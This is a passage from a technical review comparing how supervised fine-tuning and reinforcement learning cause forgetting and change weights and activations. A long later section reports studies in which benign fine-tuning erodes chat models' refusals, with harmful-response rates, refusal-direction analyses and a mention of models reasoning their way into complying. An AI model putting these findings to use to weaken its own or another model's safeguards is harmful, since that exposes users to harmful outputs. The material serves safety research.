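A KL penalty may do little to preserve performance on old tasks, because GRPO computes it only on prompts from the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound on forgetting from the KL divergence on old-task prompts, and argues that a penalty on new-task prompts can prevent forgetting only when the two kinds of prompt are similar enough. This difference between the prompts also weakens the theorem about policy gradients as an explanation of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation of why drift on the training prompts disrupts anything else.

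### The dispute over reward variance

Lai and colleagues have a different explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less. They define the "forgetting risk" of an update as its squared size, counting changes to a weight more heavily if answers to old tasks are sensitive to it. Under some technical assumptions, they derive

expected risk of an RL update = variance of the reward × risk of an SFT update + error

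For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 0.25. It falls to 0.09 when the model succeeds 90% of the time and to zero when it always succeeds. By this explanation, reinforcement learning forgets less because its updates are automatically smaller, especially on prompts where the outcome is predictable.

The formula fits GRPO poorly, although Lai and colleagues used GRPO in most of their experiments. In the formula, the advantage, which is the weight on each sampled answer, is the reward minus a baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average squared advantage is 1 whatever the variance, and the protective factor disappears. Lai and colleagues also ran SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and reinforcement learning at 10⁻⁶, so the smaller steps, rather than the reward, could account for some of the difference between the two methods.

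Chen and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the loss on the other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
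| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE forgot far less than those trained with SFT in every row, so low forgetting doesn't require an advantage estimate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the estimate mainly affects how much the model learns. The instruction-following rows don't quite fit this, because both models forgot more with REINFORCE than with GRPO without learning more. In the other rows, the REINFORCE models forgot nothing, but they also learned less, which makes forgetting easier to avoid.

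Shenfeld and colleagues say Lai and colleagues' explanation is about negative examples, which isn't quite the same as the argument about variance. Shenfeld and colleagues' result with 1–0 REINFORCE counts against both explanations. At a 90% success rate, its average squared weight is 0.9, ten times the reward variance, yet the method behaved like GRPO.

### On-policy sampling with someone else's target

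Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. both conclude that on-policy data is the decisive factor. But in reinforcement learning, the model's own samples are both the text it trains on and, once weighted by reward, the target. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separated these roles using distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher always provides the target, but either model can write the text on which the two are compared.

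One study distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, with three seeds for each setting. It varied whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence in the loss, and the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the text made little difference at either rate. In a finer sweep on an arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. With the forward-KL loss, the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting with almost no drop in accuracy on the new task. Training on their own (on-policy) text did help students solve harder versions of the arithmetic puzzles.

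These results count against the idea that on-policy text alone protects a model. They don't contradict the lemma, because in distillation the target isn't a reweighted version of the student. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes this point mathematically for SDPO, a method in which the model writes the answers and a teacher distribution with extra context determines which tokens it learns to prefer. The paper shows that a model following this teacher drifts further than the closest model with the same success rate.

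Training a student on its own text can still preserve some of its habits. In another experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with three of the four combinations of text and loss switched almost entirely to Spanish. Those trained on their own text with the reverse-KL loss mostly stayed in English. The researchers suggest that even this teacher assigns reasonable probability to an English continuation after an English opening, and that the reverse-KL loss lets the student continue in English.

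*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a conflicting result from a small experiment. It measures drift with the maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between distributions. Its "stress SFT" run and an on-policy distillation run had almost identical drift, but the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model 95%. A reinforcement-learning run with similar drift forgot almost nothing. If this holds up in larger experiments, training on a model's own text reduces forgetting in some way that the size of the drift doesn't capture. Piskorz and colleagues' students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so neither result settles the question for large models.

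### What carries over to RLHF and DPO

None of these experiments used RLHF. Like RLVR, RLHF uses on-policy sampling, but its reward differs in a way that matters for the theorem. A program that checks answers gives all the correct ones the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour B over A. A learned reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that as the penalty in the penalised objective weakens, the target keeps the starting model's proportions among tied best answers, but if one answer scores highest, the target concentrates on that answer alone.

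Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.0, B at 1.5 and both wrong answers at 0. With a β of 0.5, the target gives A a probability of 0.67 and B 0.12, and is 0.52 nats from the starting model. With a β of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.09 for A and 0.91 for B, and the distance is 3.36 nats. That is nearly as far as SFT on B alone, even though every training answer came from the model itself. B's extra half-point might reflect real quality or a layout that the reward model scores highly.

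The penalty gives RLHF a guarantee that doesn't depend on ties. Of all the distributions with the same expected reward, the target is the closest to the starting model in KL(tuned || start). RLHF with a substantial β should therefore drift no more than necessary for the reward it achieves, though the guarantee doesn't establish how much of that reward is worth having. InstructGPT used both on-policy sampling and a penalty, but its PPO stage still lowered its scores on some public benchmarks.

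The effect of DPO depends a lot on where its answer pairs come from. When they are sampled from the starting model, DPO is roughly like Self-SFT, since both train on answers the model gave before training began. DPO is closer to the SimPO experiment if the pairs come from other models, but that experiment is weak evidence about DPO because SimPO's loss doesn't include a comparison with the starting model.

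DPO's loss also constrains the model less than RLHF's objective does when the pairs cover few of the possible answers. Suppose the dataset for the four-answer prompt compares only A with C. Training could lower A from 0.30 to 0.10 and C from 0.60 to 0.02. The loss would fall because A has gained 2.3 nats on C, even though the correct answer has become less likely. The other 0.88 of the probability would go to B and D, and no pair marks D as wrong. If a program sampled new pairs from the model as it changed, D would soon appear in one and lose the comparison.

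## What changes in the weights and internal activity

Researchers have also looked inside the network to find why SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. An early result suggested that reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, leaves most of the weights unchanged. Much of that difference turned out to come from how computers round numbers.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each training stage and counted the weights that stayed the same. After reinforcement learning or preference training, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of GRPO. The paper suggested that changing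 so few weights might explain why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than SFT does.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity came from rounding. Developers usually train models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update smaller than half that gap leaves the weight unchanged. When they repeated their training in float32, a 32-bit format with far smaller gaps, the models performed identically but the sparsity disappeared.

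Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why rounding hides more of the change in reinforcement learning than in SFT. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, the rate they used for GRPO on maths, a weight of 0.02 must move in the same direction for about 20 steps before its bfloat16 value changes. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate in one of Chen and colleagues' SFT scripts, two steps are enough. Miahi and Belilovsky found that at each step about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Small changes can still add up over many steps because the training program keeps a float32 copy of the weights. Their GRPO runs became unstable at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so developers can't simply use the higher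 rates common in SFT.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the learning rate affects sparsity, most of which disappeared when they raised the rate in RLVR. They also criticised Mukherjee and colleagues for counting any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change. For a weight near 0.001, that is more than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, so the count missed some real changes. With a stricter test, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT.

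So the methods do differ, but the share of unchanged weights is mostly a crude measure of how small the changes were. Mukherjee and colleagues also showed that training only the weights that had changed in a full run produced a model that scored at least as well as the fully trained one. That also fits the rounding explanation, since the frozen weights had barely moved in the full run.

Where the training answers come from also seems to matter. SFT on a Qwen maths model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. This fits the on-policy explanation better than one based on the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. However, Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on public models whose exact training settings they didn't know, so different learning rates may explain some of the gap.

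### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR and SFT differ in where they change the weights, and that rounding exaggerates this difference. Each weight matrix in a layer can be split into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The strongest directions have the most effect on the layer's output. In the Qwen models they examined, RLVR barely rotated these directions or changed their strengths, whereas SFT did both much more. In one comparison, where both methods started from the same 14-billion-parameter pretrained model and were matched on maths performance, 68% of the weights stayed the same after RLVR and 19% after SFT.

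A small change to the weights can't rotate their strongest directions far under any training method, because the sine of the angle is at most the size of the change divided by the gap between neighbouring strengths. A small rotation therefore doesn't yet show that reinforcement learning avoids these directions. Researchers would need to compare SFT and RLVR updates of equal size to separate the effect of an update's direction from that of its size.

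Zhu and colleagues also found that RLVR changed fewer of the weights most closely tied to the strongest directions than expected by chance, and more of the weights close to zero. Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern. Bfloat16 numbers are closer together near zero, so the same change is more likely to alter the stored value of a small weight than that of a large one.

Their freezing experiment is better evidence. They applied RLVR to a 1.5-billion-parameter model but trained only about 70% of its weights, freezing large ones tied to the strongest directions. The model drifted at nearly the same pace as one with every weight trainable and reached similar accuracy. When they trained only the half of the weights most closely tied to the strongest directions, the model drifted more slowly and did worst. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't need to change the large weights frozen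 in the first run, but the experiment had no SFT run for comparison and didn't measure forgetting.

The same pattern appeared in two 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained with DPO and SimPO. Zhu and colleagues classify both methods as RLHF, but both runs were off-policy, so on-policy sampling is probably not the cause of the pattern.

Separate runs from one starting model tend to change some of the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance. However, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates share their main directions across SFT models but not across RLVR models. Mukherjee and colleagues also found similar sparsity in nearly every layer, whereas *Sparsity Curse* reports that most of the changes are in the middle layers. These findings don't establish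 a link between weight changes and forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image classifier, measures of weight change predicted forgetting much less well than drift did.

### The attention heads behind a task

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* examines attention heads and circuits, which are parts of the network larger than single weights. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, and Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct has 576 of them. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task.

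To find the circuit for chemistry questions, the researchers used pairs of questions that differed in one respect, such as the molecule. They ran the model on the first question but replaced the activity of some heads with their activity on the second. An optimiser then looked for a small set of heads whose replacement made the model give the second question's answer. This procedure gives each head a score m between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the head belongs to the circuit. The paper defines a head as vulnerable if

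m after SFT < m after reinforcement learning − δ

where δ is a fixed margin. By this definition, a head that reinforcement learning damaged more than SFT did can never count as vulnerable, so the paper's comparison with the original circuit is more informative.

The original model's circuit had 297 heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 and included 68%. Randomly chosen circuits of those sizes would include 46% and 51% of the original heads, so the SFT circuit overlapped with the original only slightly more than expected by chance. Some of the change in heads may come from the search itself. Running the search twice on the original model would show how much.

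The reinforcement-learning run used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and started from the SFT model instead of the original, so it shows the effect of reinforcement learning after SFT, not in place of it. The resulting model was further from the original than the SFT model was, even on prompts from the old tasks, yet it kept more of the circuit and more of its old abilities. If this holds for other models, comparing two models by drift can give the wrong answer about which has lost more of its old abilities.

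The paper also reports that reinforcement learning "may under-optimize new tasks", but that probably doesn't fully explain why it preserved more of the original circuit than supervised fine-tuning did. The two methods preserved similar shares when models scored low on the new task, and the gap was widest, at 15.8 percentage points, among the highest-scoring models.

A larger problem is that the study traced the circuit for chemistry, the subject of the new task, but not the circuits behind the abilities the model lost. It therefore can't show that damage to those circuits caused the forgetting. It also didn't examine refusals, whose internal mechanisms other researchers have studied.

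### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Model diffing compares a model's internal activity before and after training. Researchers run the same text through both versions, record the activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), and subtract one set from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* to test whether training on one narrow subject also changes how a model processes unrelated text.

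One study examined 33 fine-tuned models built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and most of the others had learned either to give bad advice or to play a word-guessing game. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each fine-tuned model and its base model, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false claims about baking. When they added the averages to a fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, it produced text much like its fine-tuning data.

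The researchers then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model's training was about. When it could ask the models five questions, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. Without the activation results, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. Since every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace by restoring the starting model's activity along that one direction, the models predicted the training documents worse, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better. A similar effect appears in Liang and colleagues' linear model, where SFT on a new task also raises the probability of the teacher's most common style on old prompts.

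Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents substantially reduced the trace, and with equal numbers GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. Mixing in ordinary text can also weaken the intended learning, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned the false facts less well. Broad training on chat data left little or no trace, so the cause appears to be the narrowness of the data rather than imitation itself. Minder and colleagues didn't test RLHF or RLVR, and reinforcement learning on a single narrow task might leave a trace too.

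Another kind of model diffing uses a crosscoder, an additional network that learns a common set of activation patterns, called features, for two models. It shows which features both models use and which belong to only one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* applies a crosscoder to a model before and after SFT on reasoning. SFT repurposed shared features and suppressed features found only in the starting model. The model didn't learn to reason when the researchers blocked training from changing the shared features, but it did when they instead protected the features found only in the starting model. Suppressing those features was therefore unnecessary for learning to reason in this case, and could be one source of avoidable forgetting.

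### Six preference algorithms compared

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that different preference methods change a model's internals in different ways. This counts against the idea that SFT and preference-based training each leave a distinct mark. They trained three assistant models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six algorithms, using LoRA and versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences supplied by AI. The algorithms were PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss).

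The effect was measured with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Here, the probes predict which of two answers the dataset prefers. High accuracy means the preference is easy to read from the activations. The table gives accuracy at the best layer, in per cent.

| Algorithm | Learning rate | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
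| Starting model | – | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| PPO | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| GRPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| KTO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| ORPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in all three models, PPO and SimPO had almost no effect, and DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in two of the three. The difference between on-policy and off-policy training doesn't explain these results, because PPO and GRPO both sample new answers but only GRPO had a clear effect. Although DPO and ORPO had similar effects, crosscoders showed that DPO mainly rotated shared features while ORPO weakened them.

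These results are evidence against a single internal signature for preference training. They can't show how SFT compares, because Sinha and colleagues didn't train any model with SFT alone. ORPO comes closest, since its loss includes an SFT term. It also did the most damage, lowering the Llama model's score from 6.33 to 2.12 on MT-Bench, which rates conversational ability out of ten. But ORPO also had the highest learning rate, ten times that of DPO, so the SFT term may not be the cause. The probes also used a different version of the dataset for some algorithms, which might account for part of KTO's high accuracy.

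Probe accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour. After DPO, the Llama model's probe accuracy fell by four points while its MT-Bench score rose slightly, to 6.45. After KTO, probe accuracy rose by 11 points but the MT-Bench score barely changed.

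## Loss of refusals after training on harmless task data

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that chat models answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service therefore can't protect a model just by screening customers' data for harmful examples. People can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards deliberately, but the experiments below use harmless data, and most test SFT alone.

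### How much refusal is lost

Training on a hundred harmless examples can be enough to make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied SFT to two chat models using examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with answers. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The table gives harmful-response rates and scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in per cent.

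| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama, MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful | Qwen, MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are far more fragile than general ability. Their full-weight runs on Llama are poor evidence for this, because MMLU fell by 14 points after only 25 training steps, and training on 5,000 examples left it close to the 25% expected from guessing. Those runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, at which Joshi and colleagues reproduced severe forgetting in the same model. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more convincing, because Llama lost 3 points on MMLU while its harmful-response rate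 rose by 39 points. But the same training raised Qwen's harmful-response rate by only 2 points.

Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained other copies of Llama on 256 or 10,000 refusals, after which the models answered none of the test requests harmfully. After full-weight SFT on 100 Alpaca examples, the model trained on 256 refusals answered 86% of the requests harmfully, and the model trained on 10,000 answered 60% harmfully.

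How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on the content of the data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the main LoRA runs, which used 1,600 examples each, two sets of general instructions raised the share of harmful requests that the models complied with by a median of 22 percentage points. Coding instructions raised it by 15 points. Grade-school maths (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points, but maths raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. One plausible reason for the larger effect of general instructions is that, like harmful requests, they often ask for a list of steps or a piece of writing, and the SFT data gives a helpful answer every time.

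In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained models on technical questions about telecommunications. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-response rate on one benchmark rose from 11.3% to 17.5% after training on a set of 80 questions, a fifth of which they held back for testing. The rate was 18.2% with a set of 8,000 questions and 27.0% with one of 600,000. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) found that training on maths and sentiment classification also weakened refusals. They had added the safety training to pretrained models themselves, and it may have been less robust than a commercial developer's.

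The starting model also matters. For *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) made 235 conversational fine-tunes of four models, using LoRA and other methods that train few weights. Gemma's safety declined most, Llama's changed comparatively little and Qwen's improved slightly. Results also vary by chance. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, changing the random seed while keeping the model and data fixed changed the compliance rate by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

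### Refusal in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and others, 2024) gives one explanation of why training a model to answer harmless questions can lead it to answer harmful ones. On this account, safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. A model that has written "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, and one that has written the first item of a list usually finishes the list. SFT on harmless instructions trains those same opening tokens, using answers that all begin by helping.

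A small change in how an answer begins can therefore change the whole answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and the opening determines the rest of the answer. If training cuts the refusal rate to 40%, the harmful-response rate rises from 1% to 60%. Yet KL(start || tuned) for the whole answer is only 0.86 nats, which is less than the drift in any of Chen and colleagues' SFT runs, measured on the task each run was trained on.

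Djuhera and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing telecom-tuned Llama models with the pretrained model, which had no safety training. On harmful requests, the tuned models' next-token distributions differed strongly from the pretrained model's for the first few tokens, then nearly matched them. This fits the explanation, but it would probably happen to some extent on any prompt, because the text already written largely determines what comes next. The same measurement on harmless requests would show how much of the pattern is specific to refusal.

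Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned models begin their answers with a fixed apology. For the Llama model whose earlier safety training included 10,000 refusals, the harmful-response rate fell from 60% to 2%. For the one trained on 256 refusals, it fell from 86% to 35%. The opening words therefore control much of whether an answer is harmful, though the second model often gave harmful answers even after apologising.

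They also examined the network's activity as it computed the first token of the answer. After SFT, activity favouring refusal words still grew through the layers, but activity favouring compliant words grew more. Replacing the final layer's activity with that of the model before SFT restored 96.9% of that model's preference for refusal. They take this as proof that the final layer causes the change, but it is much weaker evidence, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the first token's probabilities. Copying it would restore the refusal wherever in the network the change had started.

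### Drift along refusal-related directions

SFT could also weaken refusals by erasing the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, or by leaving the signal in place but weakening its effect on the answer. Researchers often represent this signal as a direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and others found in 2024 that such a direction controls refusal in chat models.

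Cao and colleagues used linear probes to tell these possibilities apart. They trained the probes on each original chat model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned models still represented the distinction. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

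The signal had weakened a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that separates the request from the answer. In models whose compliance had risen by at least 10 points, the median separation between harmful and harmless requests at that position was 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other models. The more a model's compliance had risen, the smaller the remaining separation, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Within a single model, the requests it complied with had also moved furthest towards the harmless side.

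SFT changes activity at this position whatever the training data, so some weakening of the harmfulness signal is expected. As a control, Cao and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish long requests from short ones. Its separation fell to 58% in the models with weakened refusals and 72% in the others, a much smaller gap between the two groups than for harmfulness. This strengthens the case for a specific link with refusal, although the model may not use the information a probe detects. In five of the eight models, the harmfulness signal had already weakened halfway through the network, which is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' emphasis on the final layer.

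*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks the refusal direction during training. In three models trained for ten epochs on a mixture of reasoning problems and dialogue, the direction rotated steadily away from its original orientation, changing most early on. The paper presents the link between this rotation and lost refusals as a guess.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines two directions in a model's weights. The danger direction is the change produced by SFT on harmful answers, and the safety direction is the change produced by DPO on safety data. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 harmless instructions. Its weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score, assigned by a reward model, fell slowly from about 5 to 4, then quickly to below 1,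 even though the weights were moving more slowly by then.

It isn't clear how much of that movement is specific to harm. SFT on any answers probably produces some of the same changes, such as a greater tendency to answer directly, and the danger direction includes those changes too. Wang and colleagues confirmed that moving the weights along this direction makes a model less safe, but they would need another direction, taken from SFT on other harmless data, to tell how much of the movement is specific to harm. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) gives a reason to expect overlap. It reports that the directions important for safety are entangled with those important for general ability, and repeats the analysis on a small Llama model whose safety training used DPO.

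### Conflicting gradients or any training at all

The gradient of a loss is the direction in the weights along which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the opposite way. After one small step on the new task,

change in safety loss ≈ −learning rate × (task gradient · safety gradient)

where the dot is the inner product. If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, the product is negative and the safety loss rises. On this account, a few training examples that conflict with safety do most of the damage, and a developer could avoid it by leaving them out.

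Guo and colleagues tested this with two published methods for ranking examples by conflict. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on the 100 Alpaca examples that each method ranked as least conflicting, and compared the results with those from 100 random examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on HEx-PHI.

| Extra safety training beforehand | Least conflicting, first ranking | Least conflicting, second ranking | Random |
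| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| 256 refusals | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 refusals | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Avoiding conflict helped in five of the six comparisons, but the rate never fell below 52%. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is, and that the general drift from any fine-tuning is enough to cause it. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because even the least conflicting Alpaca examples may conflict with safety. They are all helpful answers to instructions, and the ranking is only relative. The aggressive training settings may also have damaged refusals in a way that gentler settings would not.

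Their explanation is that refusals depend on a few highly sensitive weights near the output. They measured how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. In one matrix of the final layer, this sensitivity was 11.2 times as high after SFT on 100 examples, compared with 1.2 times as high for answers to science questions.

Higher sensitivity could be a result of losing refusals, not a cause. The measure averages the squared gradients of the refusal's log-probability, and the gradient with respect to a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the probability of a refusal's first token falls from 0.99 to 0.30, 1 − p rises from 0.01 to 0.70 and its square becomes 4,900 times as large. This would also explain why sensitivity was so low after safety training, when the model was nearly certain to refuse. To show that sensitivity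 causes the loss, researchers would have to measure it before the harmless SFT and use it to predict which models will lose their refusals.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can damage safety even if the first updates are at right angles to every direction that matters for safety. As training continues, the curvature of the task loss can bend the path of training towards those directions. The displacement along them then grows roughly with the square of training time. Because the safety loss grows with the square of the displacement, it grows roughly with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the length of training would multiply the damage by about 16.

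In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, compliance rose 22 points over 200 steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps. If compliance had grown with the fourth power of time, it would have risen less than a hundredth of a point by then. The theorem describes a loss rather than compliance, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training affected refusals directly from the first steps. The theorem may describe more gradual damage in runs where the initial conflict is close to zero.

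### SFT and RLVR in the experiment by Cho and colleagues

These explanations all concern SFT, and the experiments behind them don't show whether reinforcement learning on harmless data would do less damage. Cho and colleagues give the most direct evidence that RLVR would. They gave 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets to Qwen 2.5 models before and after fine-tuning, and a classifier labelled each answer harmful or not. On average, the harmful-response rate rose by 0.25 after SFT and fell by 0.03 after RLVR.

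These averages cover two SFT models and six RLVR models, which had different starting points. The overall change in the table weights every prompt equally, so BeaverTails, the largest of the five test sets with 1,000 prompts, has the most weight.

| Starting model | Training | Overall change, points | BeaverTails before and after, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32B chat model | SFT (s1.1) | +34 | 9.9 → 50.3 |
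| 32B chat model | SFT (OpenThinker) | +15 | 9.9 → 27.5 |
| 32B chat model | RLVR, maths | +4 | 9.9 → 15.7 |
| 7B chat model | RLVR, maths | +2 | 14.3 → 17.1 |
| 7B chat model | RLVR, code | +1 | 14.3 → 14.9 |
| 7B pretrained model | RLVR, maths | +3 | 26.1 → 28.2 |
| 7B maths model | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | −9 | 62.6 → 52.6 |
| 7B maths model | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | −20 | 62.6 → 38.0 |

The average fall after RLVR comes entirely from the two runs on the 7-billion-parameter maths model, which answered most of the BeaverTails prompts harmfully before training and so had few refusals to lose. In the other four runs, the rate rose by an average of 2.4 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model on BeaverTails, it rose from 0.099 to 0.157, or about four standard errors. Cho and colleagues tested only whether the pooled rate rose significantly, so their test could not detect a rise in one model.

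Even so, SFT did much more damage than RLVR to the same 32-billion-parameter model. But Cho and colleagues used two published SFT models, which other groups had trained on long reasoning written by another model. The comparison therefore changes both the training method and the data, and the data could matter a great deal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless reasoning data sometimes write reasoning that plays down the harm in a request, and then comply. But SFT on simpler maths can leave refusals intact. When Cao and colleagues applied SFT with LoRA to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using either GSM8K or medical questions, it complied with at most 1.0% of harmful requests, compared with 2.1% before training.

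The 32-billion-parameter model also learned much more from SFT than from RLVR. On the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition, its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3% in the two SFT models, but only to 16.7% after RLVR. On the easier GSM8K, RLVR raised its score from 95.5% to 95.6%. A model that learns so little would probably keep its refusals under almost any training method. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model is a better test of RLVR, because its score on a maths benchmark rose from 64.6% to 78.2%. It became only slightly more harmful, but it had not been fully trained as an assistant beforehand.

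The test format may also have affected the results. Cho and colleagues began every answer with an instruction to think step by step, which moves the model past the opening tokens where it would usually refuse. When they left this out for the 32-billion-parameter RLVR model, its harmfulness scores changed. Without the same check on the SFT models, it's hard to tell how large the gap would be in ordinary use.

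### What the covariance bound covers

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for RLVR to preserve safety. As with the RLHF objective, the best solution is the starting model reweighted by reward, here with a weight of exp(success / β). They divide answers into types, each with a fixed chance of being successful and a fixed chance of being safe, and show that on a given prompt

change in safety = covariance of safety and weight / average weight

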